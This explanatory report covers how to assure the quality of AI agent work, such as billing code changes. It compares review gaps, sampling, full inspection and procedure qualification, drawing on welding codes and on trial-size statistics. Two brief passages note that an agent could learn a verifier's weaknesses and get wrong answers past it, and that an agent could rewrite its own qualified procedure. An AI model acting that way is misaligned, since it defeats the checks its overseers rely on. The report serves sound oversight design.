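# Certifying AI agent work: qualified procedures, sampling and full inspection

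## Why agent work cannot all be checked, and three ways to assure it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task with little or no human help. Agents write software, draft reports and prepare decisions such as insurance approvals. Each finished piece of work is an output, and an output has a defect if it fails to meet its stated requirement, whether or not anyone notices. Certifying agent work means giving the people who rely on it good reason to expect few defects. The obvious way is to have a competent person check every output.

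Review is already falling behind in software, where agents do the most work, because they produce more code while the number of people who can read it stays about the same. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). At Meta, code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell (Houck, 2026, *What are code reviews even for?*).

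### The review gap

Software also has the best records of who checked what. On GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, a proposed change is called a pull request, and it stays open for comment until someone merges it into the project or closes it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had written for fairly popular projects. Of these, 61.38% had no recorded review. Of those that were reviewed, 58.77% were reviewed only by other AI agents. People visibly took part in reviewing about 16% of the total.

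A maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment, and Duma and colleagues note that their data cannot separate silent reading from no reading. Merge times make widespread silent reading somewhat less likely. Using the same collection, Russo (2026) found in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. Among those with no review or comment, the figure was 80%. Six minutes is enough to read a small change, and a developer may have read the code before the pull request was opened, so some silent checking surely happened, but it is unlikely to have covered most of the gap.

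The 61% also needs care because it may describe the habits of a few projects as much as general practice. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, drew on the same collection and found that one project supplied 39.3% of the merged pull requests in their pool, and two projects supplied 57.5%. Where Duma and colleagues could compare agent and human pull requests in the same projects, only 29% of the agent ones had no review. People took a visible part in 30.1% of the agent pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones, so most work of both kinds had no visible human check, and reviewers were not neglecting agents in particular.

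All those pull requests date from before August 2025, and later evidence looks better on the surface. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual figure for human work. But for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human ones. Agent work gets more independent review than human work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work.

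### A company that doubled its output

Public projects depend partly on volunteers, so a company with paid reviewers is a useful comparison. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

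The firm made up most of the difference with AI reviewers. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include a comment. Reviewers commented on about 39% of pull requests before and about 21% afterwards.

Handing review to AI has become common elsewhere. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI review, in which 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote. AI review does not seem to have made the workload easier to manage. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, which found no link between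 using AI review and having less trouble keeping up with the volume of reviews.

Still, the study by He and colleagues found no visible damage at the firm. The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Pull request authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not conclude that the missing human review had been catching little. They warn that counts of reverts and quick fixes do not capture defects, incidents and maintainability problems.

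The warning matters because a revert counts a defect only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change instead of patching it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes an agent's change to Firecrawl, a popular open-source tool, that used an undefined variable and would crash the program whenever it reached that line. The bug remained for 42 days until the maintainer removed the faulty argument, so there was no revert to count. The paper also reports on 464,900 issues that AI-written code had introduced, 22.7% of which were still in the latest versions. Most of the issues were untidy code, not failures, so that share is not an estimate of the defect rate, but it shows that flaws can remain in plain view for months.

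The revert count can stay level while defects become more common. Suppose, hypothetically, that 4% of released changes have a defect, people notice half of those, and they undo one in five of the ones they notice. Reverts then make up 0.4% of changes. If the share with a defect rises to 6% but thinner review means that people notice only a third, reverts still make up 0.4%. The count can also overstate defects. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does not use reverts as a main outcome, because some come from redesign or maintenance rather than defects.

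### How deployed teams check agents

Outside software there is no public record like GitHub's, so we have to rely on surveys. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and analysed survey answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. When asked how they evaluate outputs, 74% of respondents said that people check them and 52% said that they use an AI model as a judge. Many used both. Only 31 respondents answered that question, so the percentages are rough.

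These teams mostly keep checking feasible by limiting how many steps the agent takes on its own. In 68% of the systems, a person intervenes after at most ten steps. This works, but it takes human time on every task, and the teams built the agents mainly to save human time. The figures also describe 2025, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating them as fixed.

Two of the interviewed teams used a cheaper method. An AI judge scores its confidence in each response, the low-confidence responses go to experts, and the teams check a random sample of the rest.

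### Three methods, one example

Suppose an agent writes about 1,000 changes a month to a company's billing software. The company has three basic ways to assure that work, and it can combine them.

The company can qualify the procedure. Engineers write down exactly how the agent does the job: the model, the instructions, the tools, the automatic tests that a change must pass, and the kinds of task it may take on. Before using the agent in production, they give it trial tasks and examine the results far more thoroughly than they could examine the daily flow of work. If the results are good enough, the company releases later changes based on that trial, as long as nothing important in the written description changes.

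The company can accept work in lots, based on a sample from each. It treats each week's 250 changes as one lot, and engineers review 50 of them, chosen at random. If they find no more than an agreed number of defects, the company releases the whole lot, including the 200 changes nobody read. If they find more, the company holds the lot back and checks or redoes the rest.

Or it can inspect every output, with a person or an AI reviewer examining each of the 1,000 changes before release. Only this method examines every change, which is why it feels the safest, but a reviewer can look at a defective change and still miss the defect.

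### The escape rate

A short formula puts the three methods on one scale. It needs three quantities:

- p, the defect rate: the share of outputs that are defective before any inspection
- f, the share of outputs that someone inspects, chosen at random
- d, the detection probability: the chance that an inspection finds a defect that is present

A defective output gets caught only if someone inspects it and the inspection works. Because the choice is random, the chance of both is f·d, so the chance of slipping through is 1 − f·d. Multiplying by the share of outputs that are defective in the first place gives the escape rate, the share of all outputs that the company releases with a defect:

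escape rate = p(1 − f·d)

Let p be 4%, f 50% and d 60%. Of the 1,000 billing changes, 40 are defective. About 20 of those fall in the half that engineers inspect, and the engineers find and fix 12. The other 28 go out, an escape rate of 2.8%.

| Case | p | f | d | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4% | 50% | 60% | 2.8% |
| Inspect every change | 4% | 100% | 60% | 1.6% |
| Inspect half, but better | 4% | 50% | 90% | 2.2% |
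| Halve the defect rate | 2% | 50% | 60% | 1.4% |

Qualification lowers p only when the company rejects or repairs procedures that do badly in the trial. Holding the conditions fixed then gives some reason to expect next month's p to resemble the one in the trial. Automatic tests that run inside the procedure, before the agent hands over a change, also lower p. Full inspection sets f to 100%, and sampling sets it lower, except for lots that fail and get a complete check. Making each inspection more thorough, such as by allowing more time or using better tools, changes d.

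In the table, halving the defect rate lowers the escape rate slightly more than reading every change does, but this result depends on inspection being weak. With d at 90%, full inspection would cut the escape rate to 0.4%, while halving p and still inspecting half would only cut it to 1.1%. The case for full inspection therefore depends heavily on d, which has to be measured. Once f reaches 100%, the escape rate is p(1 − d), and only a lower p or a higher d can reduce it further.

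This is also why coverage figures like those from He and colleagues are of limited use. The firm's AI reviewers reached 84% of pull requests, so f was large, but the researchers did not measure d for those reviewers or for the people who approved changes without comment. Without d, we can't tell whether more defects escaped than before.

The formula assumes that outputs are selected at random and that fixing a defect does not create a new one. It also uses one average d for defects that may vary greatly in how easy they are to see. The two teams that send low-confidence outputs to experts will catch more than f·d if the judge's confidence tends to be lower on defective outputs, and less if it tends to be higher.

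### When inspection cannot settle the matter

For some work, d stays low however hard the reviewers try. Quality engineers call a process special when nobody can fully verify its result by checking the product afterwards. Welding is the standard example, because testing how much load a joint can take may destroy it. The ISO guideline *Quality requirements for fusion welding of metallic materials* (2024) states that testing cannot always verify the final result and that weld quality is "manufactured into the product, not inspected". Welding therefore normally needs continuous control, set procedures, or both, so welding codes test the procedure and the welder as well as the finished weld.

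Agent work resembles this when the output does not contain what a reviewer needs to judge it. A research summary that leaves out an important source can read just like a complete one, and the reviewer would have to repeat the search to know whether anything was missing. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed runs an agent for insurance approvals and learns of errors only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. In the billing example, a change that charges a customer twice when two payments arrive at the same instant could pass every test and look right to a careful reader.

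A lot of agent work, by contrast, can be checked in full. If an agent converts ten thousand dates from one format to another, a simple program can check them all, and qualifying the procedure would add little. Pan and colleagues describe coding as a rare case where compilers and test suites give quick verification, and for many requirements they do. It is easy to check whether a code change passes the existing tests. But checking whether the same change will charge every customer correctly next year is much more like checking whether a weld will hold.

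## How welding codes separate the procedure, the welder and the weld

Welding codes check the procedure, the welder and the finished weld separately, with separate rules and records for each. The *Engineering Standards Manual* of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has one volume for procedure specifications, another for records of the tests that support them and another for inspection. The rules for testing welders are in a separate section.

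Suppose a manufacturer has to butt-weld steel plates 20 mm thick, joining them edge to edge. The steel is a common structural grade that can take a stress of at least 355 megapascals (MPa) before it deforms permanently. The welder uses a hand-held gun that feeds a wire into an electric arc, while a stream of gas keeps air away from the molten metal. A joint this thick takes several runs, laid one on top of another. The rules for this hypothetical weld come from ISO's *Specification and qualification of welding procedures for metallic materials* (2017), usually known as ISO 15614-1.

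### Testing the procedure

The manufacturer first drafts a preliminary welding procedure specification, which sets out the steel, wire, gas, temperatures and electrical settings. According to *Welding procedure*, a guide from the British welding research organisation TWI, one of the manufacturer's competent welders then follows the draft to make a test piece. For a butt joint in plate, the test piece is at least 350 mm long, with at least 150 mm of plate on each side of the weld.

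An examiner has to verify both the welding and the testing. TWI's *What's new in ISO 15614-1:2017* explains that the examiner must witness the work but need not watch every run. The examiner can be an employee of the manufacturer unless a contract, another standard or the law requires an outsider, so a procedure can qualify without independent testing.

ISO 15614-1 has two levels of test. Level 1 follows Section IX of the boiler and pressure vessel code of ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Level 2 involves more testing and applies whenever a contract names no level. For the 20 mm joint, level 2 calls for these tests:

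| Test | Amount | What a pass requires |
|---|---|---|
| Visual examination | Whole weld | No cracks, no unfused areas, other flaws within set limits |
| Surface-crack detection, with a dye or magnetic particles | Whole accessible surface | Same limits |
| X-ray (or gamma-ray) or ultrasonic examination | Whole weld | Same limits |
| Tensile test | 2 specimens | At least the minimum strength specified for the plate |
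| Bend test | 4 specimens | No flaw longer than 3 mm opens up |
| Impact test | 2 sets of 3 specimens | Average meets the specified value; one result per set may be lower, but not below 70% of it |
| Hardness test | Rows of small indentations across the joint | No reading above 380 on the Vickers scale |
| Cross-section | 1 specimen, etched and photographed | Flaws within set limits |

Technicians do the non-destructive tests first, because the others require cutting up the piece. In the tensile test, a machine pulls a strip cut from across the weld until it breaks. In the impact test, a swinging hammer breaks a notched bar, and the energy the bar absorbs measures its toughness, or resistance to sudden fracture. One set of bars comes from the weld metal and the other from the heat-affected zone, the band of plate beside the weld that got hot enough to change without melting. Level 2 requires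 the impact test for plate at least 12 mm thick if the steel has a specified toughness, as this steel does.

Level 1 is much lighter. It normally requires only a visual examination, two tensile specimens and four bend specimens.

### How far one test reaches

If the test piece passes, the examiner signs a procedure qualification record, which lists the actual welding conditions and the results. The manufacturer uses the record to write the final welding procedure specification (WPS), which is the basis for the welder's work instructions. One record can support several specifications.

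The order is a little different in American practice. According to *Welding Procedure* (Bush, 2009), a column for valve makers, Section IX users make the test piece and the record first, then derive the specification from them. Bush calls it a common misconception that they write the specification first and then test it. In either order, the limits in the final specification depend on what happened in the test.

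Those limits concern essential variables, the conditions whose change beyond a set range requires a new qualification test. For the example, with both toughness and hardness requirements, level 2 gives the following ranges:

| Condition | In the test | Allowed in production |
|---|---|---|
| Plate thickness | 20 mm | 10 to 40 mm |
| Steel | 355 MPa | Same group, same or lower specified strength |
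| Preheat (plate temperature before welding) | 100 °C | 50 °C or more, if other preheating rules allow it |
| Highest temperature between runs | 200 °C | Up to 250 °C |
| Heat from the arc per millimetre of weld | 2.0 kJ | 1.5 to 2.5 kJ |
| Carbon dioxide in the shielding gas | 18% | 14.4% to 21.6% |

A test on 20 mm plate therefore covers plates from 10 to 40 mm thick. If the welder had filled the joint in a single run, the range would have been only 10 to 22 mm. A change outside any of these ranges requires a new procedure test.

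The heat figure is the voltage times the current, divided by the welder's speed along the joint. At 25 volts, 240 amps and 3 mm per second, the arc gives off 2,000 joules, or 2 kJ, per millimetre. At the same voltage and current, slowing to 2.4 mm per second raises the heat to the upper limit, and speeding up to 4 mm per second lowers it to the lower limit.

Most of these limits can be explained by how steel cools. With little preheat or arc heat, the joint cools fast, and the steel beside the weld can become hard and prone to cracking. Too much heat slows the cooling and can make the steel less tough. ISO therefore limits how far preheat may fall and how far the temperature between runs may rise. The upper limit on arc heat applies only when the joint has a toughness requirement, and the lower limit only when it has a hardness requirement.

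Adding or leaving out a heat treatment after welding always requires a new test. At level 2, switching to another maker's power source also requires one if the source has waveform control, meaning its electronics control the shape of the current. The manufacturer can switch brands of ordinary power sources freely.

Bush explains that Section IX sorts its variables into three classes. Changing an essential variable requires requalifying the procedure. A nonessential variable has to appear in the specification, but the manufacturer can change it by editing the document. A supplementary essential variable counts as essential only when the steel needs impact testing. Preheat is essential for manual arc welding with coated electrodes, so a test weld preheated to 150 °F qualifies production welds preheated to 50 °F but no colder. The maximum temperature between runs is supplementary, so a shop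 can raise it without a new test if the steel doesn't need impact testing.

#### Where the ranges come from

Committees set ISO's ranges largely by judgement. According to TWI, the committee behind the 2017 edition widened the range for pipe diameters because members considered the old one too restrictive. It also raised the hardness limit for some heat-treated steels from 320 to 350 because members agreed this would not significantly increase the risk of cracking. ISO 15614-1 says that users don't need to measure thickness precisely and should apply the general philosophy behind the values.

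The two levels also show that the approved thickness ranges are partly convention. For the same 20 mm plate, level 1 allows production on plates from 5 to 40 mm, or from 16 to 40 mm if the joint has a toughness requirement. Without that requirement, less testing allows a wider range, which would be odd if the ranges simply measured the strength of the evidence. TWI says that ISO 15614-1 and Section IX have the same purpose but are not equivalent. ISO included both levels after its committee found that it could not merge them.

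The ranges are still changing. ISO's 2025 draft of the next edition no longer treats welding position or degree of mechanisation as essential. ISO registered the final draft on 21 October 2026, but the 2017 edition and its 2019 amendment remain the published versions.

The American Welding Society (AWS) states in its *Specification for Welding Procedure and Performance Qualification* (2026) that it does not independently test the soundness of the judgements in its standards. The ranges are not arbitrary, because the committees include people from fabricators, equipment makers and testing firms, and the physics of cooling steel limits what they can reasonably agree on. But the factor of two in the thickness range is a rule that experts agreed on, not a measured boundary beyond which welds fail.

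A range is also useful only if the test piece resembles the real joint. Clamping, awkward access or a large mass of steel that draws heat away can all change a weld even when the plate thickness stays the same. For such cases, ISO's *Qualification based on a pre-production welding test* (2025) allows the manufacturer to build a test piece that copies the production joint in all essential features.

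### What one passed test establishes

According to ISO, the main purpose of procedure qualification is to show that the process is "capable of producing joints having the required mechanical properties". A procedure can be capable of producing good joints and still produce a bad one every tenth time. Two rules in ISO 15614-1 show that the test does not measure how often bad joints occur.

Technicians may cut the test specimens from places that avoid flaws, provided the flaws are within the acceptance limits of the non-destructive tests. This is reasonable, because a piece with an unacceptable flaw would already have failed. They also discard 25 mm at each end of the plate. The strength and bend results therefore describe the sound part of the weld, and specimens cut at random might have given different results.

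The other rule applies when the piece fails a non-destructive test. The manufacturer can weld one more piece, and if that fails too, the procedure fails. The manufacturer can also investigate the cause instead. If the evidence shows that the main cause was the welder's lack of skill and not the procedure, no second piece is needed, and the evidence goes into the report. A test meant to estimate the defect rate would have to count such a failure, because poor workmanship also produces defective welds in production.

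This second rule is reasonable in a system that tests welders separately, but a manufacturer that has paid for a test has a reason to blame the welder, and the examiner who reviews the evidence may work for the same company. The 2025 draft keeps the rule on cutting specimens and restructures the clause on retesting.

The test would be a weak measure of the defect rate. Suppose 30% of welds made under a procedure, at random, have a flaw that fails the non-destructive tests. If the first test piece fails, a second is tested, and the procedure passes this stage unless both fail. Its chance of passing is therefore 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%.

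The test is much better at revealing properties that are nearly the same in every weld than occasional slips by the welder. If a steel turns brittle at a given heat setting, it will probably do so in almost every joint, and one test piece is likely to reveal it. Toughness varies more than most properties, which is presumably why ISO asks for sets of three impact specimens. But a welder who loses the right angle for a second may leave a small unfused area in one joint and none in the next fifty.

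An AI agent's mistakes in billing code are likely to vary from task to task, more like a welder's slips than the hardness of steel. If the welding method were applied to agents, one passed trial would therefore show that an agent can do the job, but would reveal very little about how often it fails.

### Procedures that skip the test

AWS D1.1, the main American code for welding steel structures, lets manufacturers use some procedures without welding a test piece. For these prequalified procedures, an engineer writes the specification using only the steels, processes, joint shapes and temperatures that the code lists for this purpose.

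The conditions for prequalification are strict. *AWS D1.1:2025 · Clause 5 · Prequalification*, for example, sets a minimum preheat that depends on the steel, the process and the thickness. Electroslag and electrogas welding, which deposit a great deal of metal at once, cannot be prequalified. Prequalification replaces only the procedure test, so welders still have to pass their own test and the finished welds have to pass inspection.

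Experience is the justification for prequalified joint details. *Welding Solutions* (1998), a column from the American Institute of Steel Construction, reports that they have a long history of satisfactory performance when fabricators apply them correctly. That record covers far more welds than any single procedure test, made by many welders in many shops, but it is much less controlled. Nobody cut most of those welds open, and a joint that never carried its full design load would look satisfactory even if it was weak.

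Prequalification also does not mean that a joint suits every purpose, and AISC (2001) points to a warning about this in D1.1 itself. According to the code, these joints give the welder enough room and the right conditions to fuse sound metal into the plate. The engineer still has to decide whether a joint is right for a particular structure and its loads.

The list of eligible steels grows over time. The 2025 edition of D1.1 added A913 Gr80, a grade with a minimum yield strength of 80,000 pounds per square inch (about 550 MPa). AWS (2025) calls it the strongest steel approved for prequalified welding. Stronger steels have traditionally been harder to weld because the alloying elements that strengthen them also raise the risk of cracking. A newly listed grade cannot have decades of prequalified use behind it, so the case for including it presumably rests at least partly on other evidence.

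TWI lists several comparable shortcuts in Europe, including adopting a standard procedure and relying on previous experience. To rely on experience, the manufacturer needs documents proving that it has already welded that type of joint satisfactorily.

### Testing the welder

According to TWI, a competent welder demonstrates in the procedure test that the method works, while an examiner judges the welder's skill in the welder's test. According to STRUCTURE magazine (2014), welder qualification is meant to provide assurance that people have enough skill to make acceptably sound welds, meaning welds free enough from flaws, with an approved procedure. The strength and toughness of the metal are mainly a matter for the procedure test.

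For the 20 mm joint, an examiner supervises while the welder makes a test weld that represents the production work. If it passes, the examiner or examining body issues a certificate. The welder who made the successful procedure test piece usually does not need a separate test, because that weld can qualify both the procedure and the welder.

Like a procedure, a welder's certificate covers a range of conditions, such as the material, process, joint type, dimensions and position. In general, passing a test qualifies the welder for the conditions tested and anything easier. Welding overhead, for instance, is harder than welding on a flat bench because gravity pulls the molten metal down. If the job moves outside the certificate's range, to a harder position or another process, the welder needs a new test, even if the procedure is already qualified for the new conditions.

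The two lists of essential variables therefore differ. Under Section IX, for example, pipe diameter is essential for the welder but not for the procedure, according to TWI's *What is the qualification range for pipe diameters in ASME IX*. Welding a narrow pipe takes skill because the welder has to keep changing the angle of the gun, but the diameter makes much less difference to the metal. AWS likewise puts procedure and performance qualification in separate clauses, each with its own list of variables.

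#### How a certificate lapses

Skill can fade, so certificates need upkeep. Under ISO 9606, the international standard for testing welders, the employer or an examiner has to confirm every six months that the welder has been working successfully within the certificate's range. Without that confirmation, the certificate lapses. TWI describes three ways to keep it valid over a longer period:

- The welder takes a new test every three years.
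- Every two years, an inspector tests two welds that the welder made in the last six months of the period, by X-ray, ultrasound or destructive tests.
- The certificate continues for as long as the six-monthly confirmations do, provided that the welder stays with the same manufacturer, the manufacturer has a verified quality programme, and its records show that the welder keeps producing acceptable welds.

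The last two options use production welds, which give the employer better evidence of ordinary work than a supervised repeat test would. But two welds out of several hundred are a small sample, and the employer could choose good ones unless someone else makes the selection.

D1.1 is less strict. A welder's qualification under that code lasts indefinitely if the welder keeps using the process (Davis, 2023, *What welders and other metal fabricators should know about AWS D1.1*). ISO 15614-1 sets no expiry date for procedure qualifications and accepts tests done under earlier editions. It makes sense for procedure qualifications to last longer than welder qualifications as long as the steel, wire and equipment stay within the qualified range, since the same materials should behave the same way ten years later.

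Automation moves the skill requirement to whoever controls the settings. Under the European rules that TWI describes, people who set up or adjust fully mechanised and automatic equipment need approval when the contract or the relevant standard requires it, but people who only load and unload a welding robot do not.

At Los Alamos, welder testing has its own request form, standard tests for each craft, acceptance criteria and log. The Los Alamos manual also attaches the request form to its section on subcontracted welding.

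### Inspecting the finished weld

Once the procedure and the welder are both qualified, the manufacturer can make the production weld. An inspector then examines it, always by eye and often with non-destructive testing (NDT), which can find flaws without damaging the weld. Dye reveals flaws that reach the surface by seeping into them. Magnetic particles gather at cracks on or just below the surface of magnetic steel. X-rays and ultrasound can reveal flaws deeper inside.

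The contract and the code for that kind of structure determine how many welds get more than a visual check. Some piping codes allow inspectors to X-ray a sample of each welder's joints and to examine more if one fails. Some flaws go undetected even when inspectors examine every joint.

Inspectors have to qualify too. The results of nondestructive testing (NDT), like welds, depend on the person and the method. The Los Alamos manual has one set of requirements for welding inspectors and another for NDT inspectors, including an eyesight record. It also provides written procedures for methods such as dye, magnetic-particle and ultrasonic testing.

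The timing of an inspection can also matter, because some steels can crack some time after welding as trapped hydrogen slowly weakens the metal. For procedure tests on such materials, ISO requires a delay before NDT unless a suitable heat treatment follows the welding. Without the delay, an inspector could correctly report no cracks in a piece that cracks the next day.

NDT cannot measure the properties that the procedure test established. If the welder on the 20 mm joint moves at 2 mm per second instead of 3, the arc gives off 3 kJ per millimetre, above the limit of 2.5. The joint may have lost toughness, yet an X-ray could show a clean weld. To catch the mistake, someone would have to watch the welding or check a record of the settings and speed.

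This is the main reason for keeping both procedure control and inspection. STRUCTURE magazine's *Quality Structural Welding and Fabrication* advises against relying on inspections alone to improve weld quality, and recommends using process controls and NDT together. This is professional advice rather than a measurement, but the example of the slow welder shows why it is plausible.

### Reject rates in production

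ISO 15614-1 gives no figure for how much qualification lowers the share of bad production welds, and it does not require manufacturers to estimate one. The reasons TWI reports for changing the ranges are metallurgy, clarity and excessive strictness, not reject rates. The case for procedure tests in these documents rests on engineering reasoning and long practice, without a controlled comparison.

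Such a comparison would need similar shops to weld the same joints, some with qualified procedures and some without, and the same inspection for every weld. It would be hard to arrange because many codes and contracts require qualification. Comparing shops that qualify their procedures voluntarily with shops that don't would be easier but less convincing, because shops careful enough to do so are probably better in other ways too.

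A manufacturer's own reject rate cannot settle the matter either because, like a count of reverts in software, it leaves out the defects that nobody finds. If there are no false alarms, the reject rate among inspected welds is p·d, where p is the defect rate and d is the probability of detecting a defect. If inspectors reject 2% of welds, the true defect rate could be about 2.2% if they detect 90% of defects, or 4% if they detect 50%.

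For the 20 mm butt weld, the three layers divide the work like this:

| Layer | What people examine | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure qualification | One test piece, partly cut up for destructive tests | Combinations of steel, wire and heat that make joints weak, brittle or too hard | Occasional slips, later departures from the specification, and how often defects occur |
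| Welder qualification | A supervised test weld, then periodic confirmation or retesting | Too little skill for that kind of joint | Haste, fatigue and lapses on an ordinary day, and faults in the procedure itself |
| NDT of production welds | The actual weld, or a sample of welds | Cracks, unfused areas and cavities that the chosen method can show | Low strength or toughness without a visible flaw, flaws that inspectors overlook, and welds outside the sample |

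## Qualifying an agent procedure before its outputs are released

A company can qualify an agent procedure much as a manufacturer qualifies a welding procedure. The fixed workflow around the AI model corresponds to the welding procedure specification. It includes the model's instructions and tools, the limit on retries and the rule for handing a task to a person. Many workflows also include a verifier, an automatic component that scores each output before release. The model version corresponds to the welder, and representative tasks correspond to test pieces. Experts judge the output for each task, as technicians would examine and cut up a test weld.

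For the billing agent, the parts might look like this:

| Welding | Agent work | Billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure specification | Fixed workflow | Up to three attempts per change; release at a verifier score of 0.9 or more; otherwise an engineer takes over |
| Welder | Model version | The exact release of the model that writes the changes |
| Test piece | Representative task | A real billing request, picked at random |
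| Examination of the test piece | Expert judgement | An engineer spends two hours trying to break the change |
| Qualification record | Record of versions, tasks and results | A file that another engineer could use to repeat the trial |

Welding codes require separate tests of the procedure and the welder, so a production joint has to fall within the range of both tests. AWI (2026), an Australian welding organisation, recommends comparing the drawings, the procedure record and each welder's certificate before welding starts. This takes about an hour, while finding a gap afterwards takes weeks. The equivalent check for an agent would compare each kind of task it will receive with the kinds in the trial, and the model now running with the one used in the trial.

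### Where the comparison is loose

A welder follows a specification that someone else wrote, but an AI model often chooses many of its own steps. The number of steps it chooses depends on the agent's design. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in the US. Their designs range from workflows that the agent directs entirely to fixed program logic that calls a model only at certain points.

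Qualifying an agent with fixed logic is fairly similar to qualifying a welding procedure, because engineers can write down every step and specify which ones the model performs. At the other extreme, the written procedure may contain little more than "fix this billing error", and the model decides which files to read, what to change and how to test the result. Most of the procedure then exists only in the model's behaviour, so nobody can test it separately from the model.

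Trials therefore usually qualify the model and the workflow together, just as one test weld can qualify both a welding procedure and the welder who made it. ISO's rule that lets a manufacturer blame a failed test piece on the welder should not apply to agents. The same model will do the production work, so the company has to count its mistakes in the trial, whatever their cause.

Engineers can make the comparison closer by moving decisions out of the model. Du and colleagues recommend giving an agent one tool that takes an image at a chosen location, for example, instead of separate tools for the motors, shutters and detector. They recommend this mainly to make agents more predictable, but it also puts more of the procedure in writing. They also let agents propose updates to their own stored procedures, but an update counts only after evaluation, expert review and approval. Without that rule,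 an agent could gradually rewrite the procedure that the company had qualified. (Changes after approval are the subject of the next section.)

A trial of an agent also needs many test pieces rather than one, because the agent's mistakes vary from task to task, unlike the hardness of steel.

### How many clean trials a procedure needs

Suppose the company wants to show that the defect rate is below some limit p. Experts judge n outputs, each from a different, randomly chosen task. If the true defect rate were exactly p, each output would be correct with probability 1 − p, and all n would be correct with probability (1 − p)^n. The company wants this to be at most δ, the risk it accepts of approving a procedure that bad. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n ≤ δ, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, gives the zero-failure formula:

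n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 5% and 95% confidence, p and δ are both 0.05. The formula gives 58.4, so the procedure needs 59 correct outputs in a row.

The 95% means that a procedure with a defect rate of 5% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. A procedure that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how many bad procedures the company tries out.

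A lower confidence level requires fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to software that controls a simulated robot, gives 45 trials without a failure as enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%, or 77 trials if one failure is allowed. For 95% confidence, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the defect rate of 3/n after n outputs with no defects. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates an upper limit of 0.57% when 520 prompts produce no harmful answers. Showing that a defect rate is very low takes far more trials, as a later section explains.

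The 59-output test is hard on good procedures. One with a true defect rate of 2%, comfortably below the limit, passes with probability 0.98^59, or about 30%. The company can make the test fairer by judging more outputs and allowing a few defects:

| Defects allowed | Outputs to judge | Chance that a 2% procedure passes | Chance that a 1% procedure passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 55% |
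| 1 | 93 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% | 96% |

All four versions give a procedure with a 5% defect rate at most a 5% chance of passing, so the extra judging makes good procedures less likely to fail by chance without letting more bad ones through. The company must choose the version in advance. If it judges 59 outputs, finds a defect and then decides to continue to 93, it gives a bad procedure a second chance to pass.

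A failed test also doesn't show that a procedure is bad. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, therefore has three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. It calculates a range of plausible success rates and passes or fails a procedure only if the whole range is on one side of the required rate. With 50 trials, a required success rate of 85% and 95% confidence, a procedure passes with 48 or more successes and fails with 37 or fewer. Anything in between is inconclusive, and the company needs to run more trials.

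These numbers hold only if the test tasks are a random sample of the work the agent will do and the experts notice every defect. The company can't learn much about hard requests from 59 easy ones, or about other requests from 59 runs of the same one. If experts catch only 80% of defects, the 5% limit from 59 clean results applies only to the defects they can catch, and the true defect rate could be as high as 5% / 0.8, or about 6.3%. To get back to a 5% limit, the company would need 74 clean results.

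### Choosing among several rules

Companies usually test more than one version of a workflow. They might compare several verifier thresholds and retry limits, then keep the version that looks best. Each additional version raises the chance that at least one looks good by luck. If ten candidate rules each have a true defect rate of 5%, and the company tests each on its own 59 outputs, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%.

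A simple fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk δ by the number of candidate rules. With ten rules, δ falls from 0.05 to 0.005, and each rule needs 104 correct outputs in a row instead of 59. The correction is valid even when the rules share test outputs, but it can be stricter than necessary.

The retry limit needs particular care because each retry gives the agent another chance to get a wrong answer past the verifier. Suppose a verifier passes 10% of wrong answers, and an agent keeps producing new wrong answers to a task it can't do. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of ten answers is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) points out that the agent can make this worse by learning the verifier's weaknesses from its feedback.

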